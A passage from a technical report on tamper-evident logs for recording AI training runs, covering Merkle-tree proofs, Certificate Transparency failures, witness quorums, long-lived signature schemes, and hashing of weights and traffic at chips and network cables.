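To see why, suppose a verifier saved R_3, which covers the true third entry, and later accepts a consistency proof to R_7′, the root of a log with 9 × 10^25 in its third entry. Let p, q, r and s be the hashes in that proof where L_3, L_4, N_12 and N_567 should be.

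1. The check on the old root succeeded, so H(0x01 || r || p) = R_3. The original log also gives H(0x01 || N_12 || L_3) = R_3. Either these two inputs differ and form a collision, or p = L_3.
2. The check on the new root succeeded as well, so the verifier's calculation and the altered log both lead to R_7′. Compare the two from the root downwards, through the node over the first four entries and the node over the third and fourth. The outputs agree at each of these places. Either the inputs differ and form a collision, or they are the same and the comparison moves down a level. If there is no collision on the way, p = L_3′.
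3. In that case L_3 = L_3′. But one is the hash of an entry with 1.2 × 10^26 and the other of an entry with 9 × 10^25, so these two entries are the collision.

Only five pairs of inputs need to be compared here, and a log of a million entries would need a few dozen. Anyone who can produce a false proof can therefore find a collision with almost no extra work. The argument does not use the signing key, so it holds even against the operator. It assumes that both calculations use trees of the same size, which is another reason to sign the size.

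Benjamin Dowling and colleagues analyzed CT more fully in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (2016). They proved that CT protects verifiers against a dishonest operator, and an honest operator against monitors who try to frame it, provided the hash function is collision resistant and nobody can forge signatures. The proofs cover what verifiers can detect when they run the checks and have the relevant tree heads, but not false or missing entries. Crosby and Wallach note that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular tree head can tamper freely with the entries that only that tree head covers.

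### How real logs have failed

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, a monitoring service run by Andrew Ayer raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log operated by the certificate authority DigiCert. The root that the service computed from the first 65,569,149 entries didn't match the root that DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. Ayer computed the correct hash of that entry and flipped each of its 256 bits in turn. Flipping the last bit of the first byte gave the hash in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit before DigiCert signed the root.

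DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have needed a record whose hash equalled the corrupted value, and finding one would take about 2^256 hash computations. It could have signed a corrected root, but monitors treat two different roots for the same number of entries as proof that someone has altered the log.

In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) announced that Chrome would drop the log and said the fault would cause errors in entry downloads and in consistency proofs that spanned the damaged entry. A proof built only from the stored hashes should still have connected the signed tree heads, because DigiCert had computed those tree heads from the corrupted hash. But a monitor that rebuilt the tree from the entries would always get a root that didn't match the signed one. In a message to the CT policy mailing list, Ayer wrote that nobody could check the receipt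 for the damaged entry either, because a client would look for the correct hash and not find it in the tree.

The operator of another log, Nimbus 2018, had been able to repair it because the signed tree was correct. The server was returning the wrong entries, so the operator only had to make it return the right ones. An operator can restore a damaged record from a backup if the signed hash is correct, but it can't correct a hash it has already signed.

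Other logs have failed for more ordinary reasons. Some of DigiCert's later Yeti logs had database failures that it could not recover from (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*), and another had unrecoverable errors in 2025 (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). In 2020 an intruder obtained a log's private key and could have signed receipts for certificates that were never in the log. A stolen key doesn't let anyone alter the entries under tree heads that verifiers have already saved.

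Two incidents had more to do with what outsiders could see. In January 2022, DigiCert's CT1 log published 1,780 entries after the company had announced the log's shutdown. A message in the thread *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* noted that for seven days there had been valid receipts for entries that no monitor could read. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, found entries with incorrect timestamps in its Oak 2022 log. According to the incident report *Oak 2022*, a repair in December 2021 had missed the problem, and the email that prompted an investigation arrived more than three months later. Detecting such problems depended on somebody checking the logs, which anyone could have done.

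### Living without repairs

The loss of Yeti 2022 did not harm web users, because each certificate has receipts from several logs and browsers had planned for failures. An AI developer with only one log would have no backup if it failed. To avoid this, the developer could send every entry to two or three logs on separate systems. It could also have a second machine rebuild the root from the stored records before signing each tree head, which would have exposed Yeti's flipped bit before the signature was made.

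If a log fails anyway, the operator can close it and start another. Laurie and colleagues describe a closing procedure in which the operator publishes a final tree head, may then destroy the signing key, and keeps the old entries available. A developer could make that final tree head the first entry of the new log, followed by an explanation of the fault. Verifiers could still compare the old history with the new one.

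A dishonest developer might rewrite a record and blame the change on a cosmic ray. Verifiers can check that excuse with Ayer's test. The hash of a rewritten record would differ from the original hash in about half its bits, and the chance that it would differ in exactly one bit is 2^-248. A developer could also log a random value with no record behind it and later claim that a disk failure had destroyed the record. No calculation can refute that claim, so the rules for an AI log would have to treat an entry that the developer can't open as a violation, or at least as grounds for an inspection.

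The same rigidity makes it hard to remove records that the operator has good reason to delete, such as personal data, unless the tree contains only commitments to them.

### Tiles and browser rules in 2026

Certificate Transparency logs have kept the Merkle tree but changed how they deliver it. In the older design, RFC 6962, a client asks the server for a specific proof, and the server computes it from a database. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt was paying nearly a million dollars a year to run its logs in the cloud. Each database held 7 to 10 terabytes, and clients that tried to read a whole log could overload it.

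The newer design, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, divides the tree into files called tiles, each with up to 256 hashes or entries. The server only has to serve files, and clients assemble the proofs themselves. Russ Cox's *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) had explained the method and estimated how much data it requires. For a log of 100 million records, a typical proof requires three full tiles of 8 kilobytes and one partial tile of 192 bytes. That is much more data than the proof alone, but clients can cache and reuse the tiles.

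Tiles would make an AI log cheap to publish. A million leaf hashes take up 32 megabytes, so a developer could put them on an ordinary web server and any verifier could keep a full copy. Tile-based logs also usually add an entry before issuing its receipt, which removes the waiting period that operators of earlier logs sometimes exceeded.

In March 2025, Chrome began accepting receipts from tile-based logs, provided each certificate also had one from an older log (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). New tile-based logs must add entries within a minute. In November 2025, DeBlasio proposed dropping the requirement for a receipt from an older log, from mid-March 2026 at the earliest (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). Let's Encrypt stopped adding to its old logs in December 2025, after McPherrin (2025) confirmed the plan that month in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs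 going Read-Only*. It now runs only tile-based logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

Browsers enforce logging by rejecting certificates that lack the required receipts. Firefox requires two receipts for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from logs run by different operators (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). Google also monitors the logs, using software that checks whether they are available, include the certificates they should and remain consistent (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Google's engineers aim to respond to problems within a day.

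*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate format with public logging built in, partly because signatures that resist quantum computers are so large. A browser would check an inclusion proof as part of checking the certificate. Regulators could apply a similar rule to AI by refusing to approve a model unless the developer supplied inclusion proofs for its training and evaluation entries. The developer would then have a reason to log every model it hoped to release, but not the runs it meant to keep secret.

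## Witnesses and signatures: stopping an operator from showing two histories

A developer can create a split view by keeping two Merkle trees that differ in their third entry. The entry lists 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the regulator's tree and 9 × 10^25 in the public's. The developer signs the root R_7 for the regulator and R_7′ for the public. When it logs an eighth run, it adds the entry to both trees and sends each audience a consistency proof for its own tree. Both proofs are correct because the developer has only appended to each tree.

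The developer can't merge the two logs later, because a proof that the public's log extends R_7 would contain a hash collision, like any other false consistency proof. The developer therefore has to maintain both versions forever and never send a client the wrong one. In *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, Cox argues that this makes eventual detection more likely, since one mistake or one comparison between two clients would expose the split.

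### Comparing tree heads

Verifiers can look for a split view by comparing the tree heads they have saved. Two heads with the same size but different roots, both signed by the developer, prove a split view. If the sizes differ, the verifiers need a consistency proof, which a dishonest developer might withhold and blame on a faulty server. A verifier that holds all the leaf hashes doesn't need the developer's help, because it can compute the root for any earlier size. For eight entries, those hashes take up 256 bytes.

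Users of the Go programming language can already make this comparison. Google runs the Go checksum database, a public log of the hashes of Go software packages, and each programmer's tools save the latest tree head they have received. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* lets anyone upload that head and check whether it is consistent with the heads the service has obtained. The service publishes any inconsistent head as evidence. As of February 2026, it had verified the database's first 50,138,204 records and listed no inconsistent heads.

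Verifiers also need software that relies only on data the proofs cover. OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026) describes a flaw in Go's tools that could let a dishonest checksum database and a dishonest download server together give a programmer malicious code that nobody could detect by examining the log.

A verifier may also act on a false head before any comparison happens, and comparison requires verifiers to talk to each other. A rival state and a regulator bound by confidentiality might never do so.

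### What a witness does

A witness is an independent party that cosigns a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. If verifiers reject heads without enough of these cosignatures, the developer has to get witnesses to cosign a second history before any verifier will accept it.

In C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from a community cryptography project, the developer sends the witness the new tree head, the size of the last head the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness then takes these steps.

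1. Check the developer's signature, using the public key on file for that log.
2. Check that the old size in the request matches the last head it signed for this log, or zero if it has never signed one. If not, refuse and reply with the correct size.
3. Check that the new size is no smaller than the old one. If the sizes are equal, the roots must be identical.
4. Verify the consistency proof from the saved root to the new root.
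5. Save the new size and root.
6. Sign the new head together with the current time, and return the signature.

Suppose the witness has signed R_7. If the developer then submits R_7′, the witness refuses to sign it because the sizes match but the roots differ. The witness also refuses an eight-entry head built on R_7′, because the consistency proof fails. It may keep either request as possible evidence of misbehaviour, since each carries the developer's signature.

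The witness has to check the old size and save the new head as one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise, even an honest witness can sign two conflicting histories. Suppose two requests arrive together, one extending the log from seven entries to eight and the other from seven to nine. The witness checks both against seven, saves the head for nine, and then overwrites it with the head for eight. The developer can then submit a different ninth entry, and the witness will sign a second head for nine.

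A witness stores only one head per log and never needs to see an entry, so it will co-sign a log that contains a false operation count. Its first signature on a log is also weaker than later ones, because it has no saved head to check against and signs whatever history the developer presents. A developer should therefore enrol its witnesses before logging the first run.

### How many witnesses must sign

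A verifier can't know which witnesses are honest, so it asks for signatures from at least k of n named witnesses. Suppose the developer obtains k signatures on the true head, from a set S of witnesses, and k on a conflicting head, from a set T. The two sets together contain at most n witnesses, so

|S ∩ T| = |S| + |T| − |S ∪ T| ≥ 2k − n.

If clients accept a log head only when at least k of n witnesses have signed it, any two accepted heads share at least 2k − n signers. An honest witness never signs two conflicting heads, so a split view is impossible when 2k − n exceeds the number of dishonest witnesses.

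With n = 5 and k = 4, the two heads share at least three signers, so the rule withstands two dishonest witnesses. Suppose witnesses A and B will sign anything, while C, D and E are honest. The developer still needs two honest signatures on each head, four in all, so at least one of the three honest witnesses would have to sign both heads, and it will refuse. If C is dishonest too, the developer can get D's signature on one head and E's on the other, and the split view succeeds.

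| Signatures required, out of 5 | Signers that two heads must share | Dishonest witnesses withstood | Absent witnesses withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A bare majority of witnesses gives little protection. A witness also counts as dishonest here if someone has stolen its key, or if it has restored an old backup and lost its record of what it signed.

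The rule assumes that all verifiers use the same list of witnesses. If the developer could give the regulator and the public lists with no witnesses in common, it could show them different histories even if every witness were honest. Sigsum, a system for publicly logging software signatures, puts the list and the quorum in a policy that verifiers must have. Rudberg (2026) explains in *Named policies for Sigsum* that the project now builds policies into its tools and should never change one after releasing it. One of its test policies requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two such quorums are only guaranteed to share one witness, so a single dishonest witness could make a split view possible.

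An operator can also mislead a verifier with a genuine but old head, a problem Sigsum (2021) describes in its design notes. The developer could show the regulator the log as it stood at two entries, before the large run, and show its customers all seven entries. The two heads don't conflict, so they don't prove misbehaviour. The remedy is the timestamp in each cosignature. C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a timestamped cosignature as a statement that, at that time, the signed tree was the largest consistent one the witness had seen.

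If the customers hold four of the five witnesses' signatures from yesterday on a log of seven entries, and the regulator insists on four from today, the two heads share at least 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 signers. An honest witness that signed a head for seven entries yesterday will not sign one for two entries today. If the customers accept three signatures, the minimum overlap falls to 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, which protects against only one dishonest witness. According to the C2SP protocol, parties who monitor a log may need more cosignatures than its other users do, but the protocol does not specify how they would get them.

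### Blockchains and timestamping services

An operator can also give everyone the same tree heads by publishing them on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) do this for logs of AI agents' actions. Their software builds a Merkle tree over each batch of events, hashes its root together with the previous batch's result, and writes the new 32-byte value to the chain. With 100 events in a batch, they put the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 events, about a fifth of a cent per value. At that price, a developer could publish a tree head every day for less than a dollar a year.

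The blockchain does not check that one head extends another, so verifiers still need consistency proofs. The developer could also open two blockchain accounts, then direct the regulator to one and the public to the other. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues have each operator announce its official account separately, for example in a signed document, and everyone must receive the same announcement. If two values for the same batch appear under one account, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

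Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five methods and conclude that only a blockchain removes the need for the parties to agree on a trusted intermediary in advance. That matters in a dispute between strangers, but a law or treaty on AI could name the witnesses. They accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor.

A timestamping service receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes regular timestamps for a log of AI agents' actions, eventually from "qualified" providers, whose timestamps EU law presumes to be accurate. If the developer rewrites the third entry in December, it can't get a timestamp from June for the new tree head. But the service will stamp any hash without comparing it with earlier ones, so the developer could have R_7 and R_7′ stamped a minute apart and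 show them to different audiences. Timestamps therefore prevent backdating but not a split view planned from the start. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could also suppress records before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or co-signing.

### Which signatures to use for decades

If a developer signs two conflicting tree heads, the signed heads are evidence that anyone can check years later. The signatures do not make the log append-only. C2SP forbids a log from signing inconsistent heads, but enforcing that rule requires witnesses or verifiers who compare the heads they have received.

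Evidence of this kind is reliable only while the signature scheme remains secure. Regulators may want to examine a training record decades after the run, which favours different schemes from those that suit a web browser.

| Scheme | Signature | Public key | Security depends on | Designed to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 32 bytes | elliptic curves | no |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | lattices | yes |
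| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | a hash function | yes |
| Threshold Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 32 bytes | elliptic curves | no |

Ed25519 signatures are small, fast and widely used, but a large quantum computer could recover the secret keys, and the December 2026 warnings about elliptic curves also apply to them. The 2024 version of C2SP's cosignature format supported only Ed25519, but the specification now recommends ML-DSA-44 for new deployments.

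ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK, the candidate scheme that Anthropic's model weakened, also uses lattices but depends on a different problem, and the attack does not carry over to ML-DSA. SLH-DSA is the more conservative choice because it relies only on a secure hash function, which the log already needs.

Signature size hardly matters here. If the developer and four witnesses all sign one tree head a day for 30 years, the signatures take up about 3.5 megabytes with Ed25519, 133 megabytes with ML-DSA-44 and 430 megabytes with SLH-DSA-128s. Signing with SLH-DSA is slow, but fast enough for once a day.

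In a threshold scheme, several parties each hold a share of one secret key, and any k of them can jointly produce a single signature. FROST, the best-known example, can produce ordinary Ed25519 signatures. C2SP lists a protocol that lets the parties generate the shares together, so that none of them ever has the whole key. If each party performs a witness's checks before helping to sign, the 2k − n rule still holds, and the verifier needs only one public key.

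For an AI log, separate witness signatures are still better than a FROST threshold signature. A FROST signature does not show which parties took part, so if two conflicting heads appeared, nobody could tell from the signatures which witnesses had cheated. Separate signatures would identify every witness who signed both heads. Threshold signing makes more sense inside the developer's company, where it would prevent one employee or one stolen machine from signing a tree head alone.

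### If a key leaks or a scheme is broken

Someone who steals the developer's signing key can't change entries under saved tree heads, but could add a false eighth entry. The witnesses would co-sign it because the request would carry a valid signature from the log's key, and they would then reject the developer's real eighth entry as inconsistent. The developer would have to announce the theft and open a new log that starts from the last undisputed head.

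A dishonest developer could disown an awkward head by claiming that its signing key was stolen. Regulators could require a developer to accept every earlier head that it goes on to extend, unless it reports a theft within a few days. A timestamp on the signature also helps by showing that the signature existed before the supposed theft. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, from the internet standards body IETF, defines a way to attach one. Forward-secure signatures stop a thief from backdating heads, but not an operator that kept its old keys.

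If someone steals a witness's key, the quorum can tolerate that witness as one more dishonest member. A break of the signature scheme itself is worse, because anyone could then forge the developer's signature and all the cosignatures on a head dated years earlier. A verifier that saved R_7 would still know it was genuine but could no longer prove that to others.

The developer and the witnesses can prevent this by signing the latest tree head with a new scheme before the old one is broken. The head's root covers every earlier entry, so one new signature from each of them protects the whole log. Before they sign, the developer adds an entry with a hash of all the old heads and their signatures, to preserve those heads as evidence.

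Nobody can be sure of acting in time, particularly if the developer's own models might find the attack, so it is safer to sign with two unrelated schemes from the beginning. *Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure and CMS* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2025) combines ML-DSA with older schemes such as Ed25519 for this reason. For records kept for decades, ML-DSA with SLH-DSA would be stronger, since neither depends on elliptic curves. Verifiers must require both signatures, because if they accept either one alone, an attacker only has to break the weaker scheme.

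### Witness networks in 2026

The best-known witness network consists of 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small purpose-built computers that volunteers keep in different parts of the world. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes it and its predecessor, which monitored the Go checksum database and Sigsum's logs, among others. Google's TrustFabric team operates all the devices, so, as the post acknowledges, trust in the network depends on one organisation's reputation. A faulty software update could affect every device at once. Even if the devices were independent, requiring eight signatures would guarantee only that any two sets of signers have at least one device in common.

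Most of the newer witnesses are not ready for serious use. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed development and staging witnesses from Google and said a production one was still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users are fairly likely to encounter bugs. In late November, IPng Networks had no launch date for its production witness, though it had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. It promises to support that witness until December 2029, which is short for records that should last decades.

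Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis each run a production witness for Sigsum. Rudberg calls it a weakness of the policy that all three have the same parent company. A verifier worried about pressure on that parent should count the three witnesses as one.

The main obstacle is finding enough independent institutions willing to run witnesses for a long time. An AI log would put very little load on them, and the software is fairly easy to write. Valsorda added a transparency log to a small online service in under 500 lines of code.

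### The SCITT architecture

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product. The IETF published this architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement, such as a test report, and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. An AI developer could register its training and evaluation entries this way, or only their hashes if the entries are confidential.

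Birkholz and colleagues require the log to be append-only and to show the same sequence to everyone with access. Each service chooses how to achieve this, whether with trusted hardware, agreement among several machines or cryptographic evidence. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A developer that ran its own service could therefore present split views without anyone being able to tell from the receipts. A regulator that adopted SCITT would need to separately require consistency proofs, named witnesses and a quorum.

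The architecture's advice on stolen keys is also unsuitable for a log whose operator is the adversary. It allows a service to roll its log back to an earlier point after a compromise and issue new receipts. A developer could therefore claim its key was stolen and drop every entry since the supposed date of the theft. The rules for an AI log should instead require the developer to keep all co-signed entries and mark the disputed ones.

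Work on the supporting standards is well advanced. *ML-DSA for JOSE and COSE* (Prorock and Steele, 2026) specifies how to use ML-DSA in COSE, the format SCITT uses for signatures. According to slides from a July IETF meeting (2026), the receipt format and a format for signing hashes had become standards, and the programming interface was awaiting publication. Before the meeting, participants had registered one statement with two independent services and verified both receipts. The group then considered whether to wind down or take on new uses, several of which involve AI models and agents.

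A single-author Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF in August 2026 is closer to the AI developer's situation. In its design, the party producing the entries also runs the log, and outside witnesses check the log's heads. A SCITT service can be one of the witnesses.

### Who could witness an AI developer's log

Even a rival company or a foreign government could be a witness without seeing any trade secrets, provided the log's leaves are salted commitments. The witness then learns only how many entries the log has and when the developer adds them. A developer that also wants to hide the number of runs can add dummy entries on a fixed schedule.

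Independence is harder to secure. An investor in the developer, or a cloud company that sells it computing power, would lose money if the log exposed a violation. An auditor that the developer pays has a milder form of the same conflict. Rival developers have the skill and the motive to catch a cheat, but they could also agree to overlook each other's split views. Universities and nonprofits such as Let's Encrypt, which already runs public logs, have less at stake. The national regulator is an obvious witness for domestic law, but a rival state would suspect it of helping the domestic developer, and would also suspect any university or nonprofit that the same government could compel.

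With five witnesses and a quorum of four, three colluding witnesses can create a split view, so a rival state should accept no more than two from the developer's country. The rival state will probably want two of its own. But then either side can stop the log by having its two witnesses refuse to sign, which leaves only three signatures.

Seven witnesses with a quorum of five would avoid this. Two conflicting heads would share at least three signers, so two colluding witnesses could not create a split view. If two witnesses refused to sign, the other five could continue. In general, to withstand f witnesses who may collude or refuse, the quorum is k = n − f, and the condition 2k − n > f becomes n > 3f. Each side could appoint two of the seven, and the other three would have to come from countries that neither side controls.

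## Records of training compute: hashes taken at the chip and at the network cable

Witnesses can keep a developer from showing different versions of the log to different people, but they will co-sign a false operation count because they don't check whether it is true. Several researchers have therefore proposed taking hashes during the training run, on the chips or on the network cables. The log entry would then have to match evidence that the developer didn't write.

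### Hashing the weights on the chip

The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Large models don't fit into one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds part of the weights, called a shard, and updates it at every step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware (its built-in, low-level software) occasionally record that shard.

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly stops the chip.
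2. It copies the shard to storage that the developer controls and computes the shard's hash.
3. It writes the hash to memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and the chip resumes only after the server confirms receipt.
4. Months later, an inspector picks the chip, reads its hashes, and asks the developer for the shard behind each one.

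The moment has to be random because a developer that knew it in advance could load harmless weights just beforehand.

The scheme works only if, in the last step, nobody can find a second input that matches the shard's hash. Shavit calls the shard "the only input" that matches, although countless inputs share any 256-bit hash. If the developer could find a second one, it might answer with a shard from a small, permitted run that it had also carried out, then hand over that run's genuine records and pass every later check. The developer decides what its chips hold in memory, so the hash function must be collision resistant, and the developer must not hold a trapdoor to it.

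The verifier also has to trust the firmware. Chips can refuse firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, but an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat that protection. Most such attacks leave physical damage that is very hard to hide, so Shavit wants inspectors to examine the chips in person.

### How many chips to inspect

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so the verifier can inspect a random sample. Shavit calculates the number of chips s to inspect in each period of T_m days:

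s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

Here *H* is the number of operations above which a rule applies, *T* is the length of the run in days, and *p* is the desired chance of catching the run. The developer owns *C* chips, each performing *a* operations and saving *f* snapshots a day on average.

A run of H operations needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression 1 − e^(−f × T_m) is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Their product, q, is the chance that one inspection finds evidence. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)^n, and the fraction in square brackets is the value of n at which this chance falls to 1 − p. The factor T_m/T spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

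One row of Shavit's table covers a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, close to the true size of the run in the third entry. It assumes Nvidia H100 chips working at full speed, a snapshot every ten days, 30-day inspection periods and a 90% chance of detection. The verifier would have to inspect 60 chips a year if the developer owned 100,000, and 6,020 if it owned ten million.

These figures apply to a developer that goes far over the limit. Snapshots from the first H operations don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least 2H. The margin is smaller in the running example, where only snapshots from the last 3 × 10^25 operations contradict an entry of 9 × 10^25. With 3 × 10^25 in place of H, the formula still gives only about 250 inspections a year for 100,000 chips.

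### From a shard to an operation count

A shard alone doesn't show how many operations produced it. The developer must also supply what Shavit calls a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved during training. To protect trade secrets, the developer first hands over only hashes of these records, and later reveals the records themselves inside an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. Repeating the whole run there would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier reruns only selected segments between consecutive saved copies.

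Collision resistance doesn't rule out a false transcript, because two different training histories might end in the same shard. The developer could claim that the shard came from the random starting weights, before any training. Or it could report the run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as two runs of 6 × 10^25, with the second starting from the first one's final weights. Shavit would block both claims by requiring every run to start from weights generated from a short seed by a known procedure that the verifier can repeat.

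The firmware could also log a hash of the settings and data before the run begins. The developer would then have to invent any false history before knowing which weights the chips would record. This doesn't work as well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run.

The methods for checking transcripts remain the weakest part of the scheme. They are heuristics, and researchers have found ways to defeat some of them. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

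### Hashing the traffic at the cable

Two rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip maker's firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that does the hashing off the chip. It intercepts every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hashes the content of all traffic, in groups of packets whose size the two states agree on.

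| | Developer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | sees and stores it | never sees it |
| Hashes | recomputes them as a check | relies on a processor in the device to compute them |
| Records kept | the traffic, and a list of which outputs lie under which hash | the hashes and their times of arrival |

The developer has good reason to distrust the hashing processor, which reads confidential traffic and reports to the verifier. A passive optical splitter made of fused glass fibres lets the developer see what the processor sends, by diverting part of the light on its way to the verifier. The developer recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic and would notice if the processor sent anything else. Both sides can inspect the splitter, which contains no electronics or software. Further components, which each side can watch in the same way, keep hidden messages out of the traffic and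 the hashes, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, a fragment of text. The model gives one answer of 120 tokens and another of 70. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the developer looks it up in its list and sends both requests and both answers to a secure facility. The facility rebuilds the 150 packets, hashes them and compares the result with the challenged hash. The facility can also rerun the model to check that it gives those answers.

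Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes how to handle a failed check. A developer that can't produce traffic matching the hash fails the challenge outright. If the traffic matches but rerunning the computation gives a different output, the developer may have lied about the computation or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides investigate.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. They assume the worst case, in which every token travels in its own 200-byte packet and every packet is hashed separately. The verifier would then store 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and the developer would store 1,260 petabytes of traffic. They estimate that disks for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of the data centre. Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce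 the verifier's storage to 2 petabytes a year.

A Merkle tree would reduce the verifier's storage much further. Cankaya suggests that the devices could sign the roots of growing Merkle trees, so that nobody could drop a hash on its way to the verifier without leaving a trace. The verifier could then keep only the signed roots and leave the hashes with the developer. An inclusion proof takes only 53 hashes, or 1.7 kilobytes, even in a tree over a full year's 6.3 × 10^15 hashes.

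The device adds no salt, so the verifier might recover short messages by hashing guesses until one matches. A model typically chooses each token from about 200,000 possibilities, so a packet with one token in a standard wrapper would take at most that many guesses. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending about ten tokens per packet or hashing many packets together.

These estimates are for a data centre that answers customers' requests. Training is harder to record this way, because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other and far less with the outside. According to Cankaya, the verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit or tap its much faster internal networks, probably by random sampling. If the cluster were sealed, the hashes would cover the data that went in and the weights that came out, but the verifier would still need to rerun parts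 of the training to check the operation count.

### Hashing billions of numbers

Weights and the intermediate results of training are tensors, large arrays of numbers. An ordinary hash function works through its input in order, which would hold up thousands of chips. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe AFTUNE, a system that lets the customers of a cloud company check how it adapted a model for them. The company keeps the records and is also the suspected cheat, as the developer is here. AFTUNE divides a tensor X into m chunks of equal size, hashes them all at the same time on the AI chip, and then hashes the list of results:

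h_k = H(chunk_k), for k = 0, 1, …, m − 1

H(X) = H(h_0 || h_1 || … || h_(m−1))

This is in effect a Merkle tree with a single layer of branches, and it binds the numbers for the same reason a Merkle tree does. However, the formula doesn't cover the tensor's shape, so a 4-by-6 array has the same hash as an 8-by-3 array with the same numbers in the same order. A log should therefore record the shape and the number format with the hash.

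AFTUNE also saves work by hashing only at the edges of blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The customer receives all the hashes before choosing which blocks to check, so the company can't know in advance which blocks will go unchecked. Training took 11% to 36% longer on two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, mostly because of the hashing. The percentage increase was smaller for larger models and larger blocks.

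### Why a rerun gives a different hash

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. If a chip adds 1 to 100,000,000, the result rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1 instead. AI chips add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. An honest rerun may therefore differ from the original in the last digit of some weights, in which case the hashes won't match.

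Jin and colleagues handle this with two checks. The stored tensors must match their hashes exactly, because nobody has a reason to change a stored file. The verifier then recomputes the block from the stored inputs and compares the results with the stored outputs, allowing a small difference. A dishonest company could try to hide changes within this tolerance. In tests on models answering requests, the rounding errors with a common 16-bit format were too large for the check to be much use, but with 32-bit numbers they were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

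Another solution is to make the computation exactly repeatable. According to Cankaya, a developer that avoids operations whose order depends on timing needs to record only the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. A verifier can then reproduce every rounding step, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for answers from a model with four billion parameters, but not for a large training run.

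*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. But when developers split individual layers across several chips, the existing settings for repeatability cut the bandwidth between those chips by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes new software for that case.

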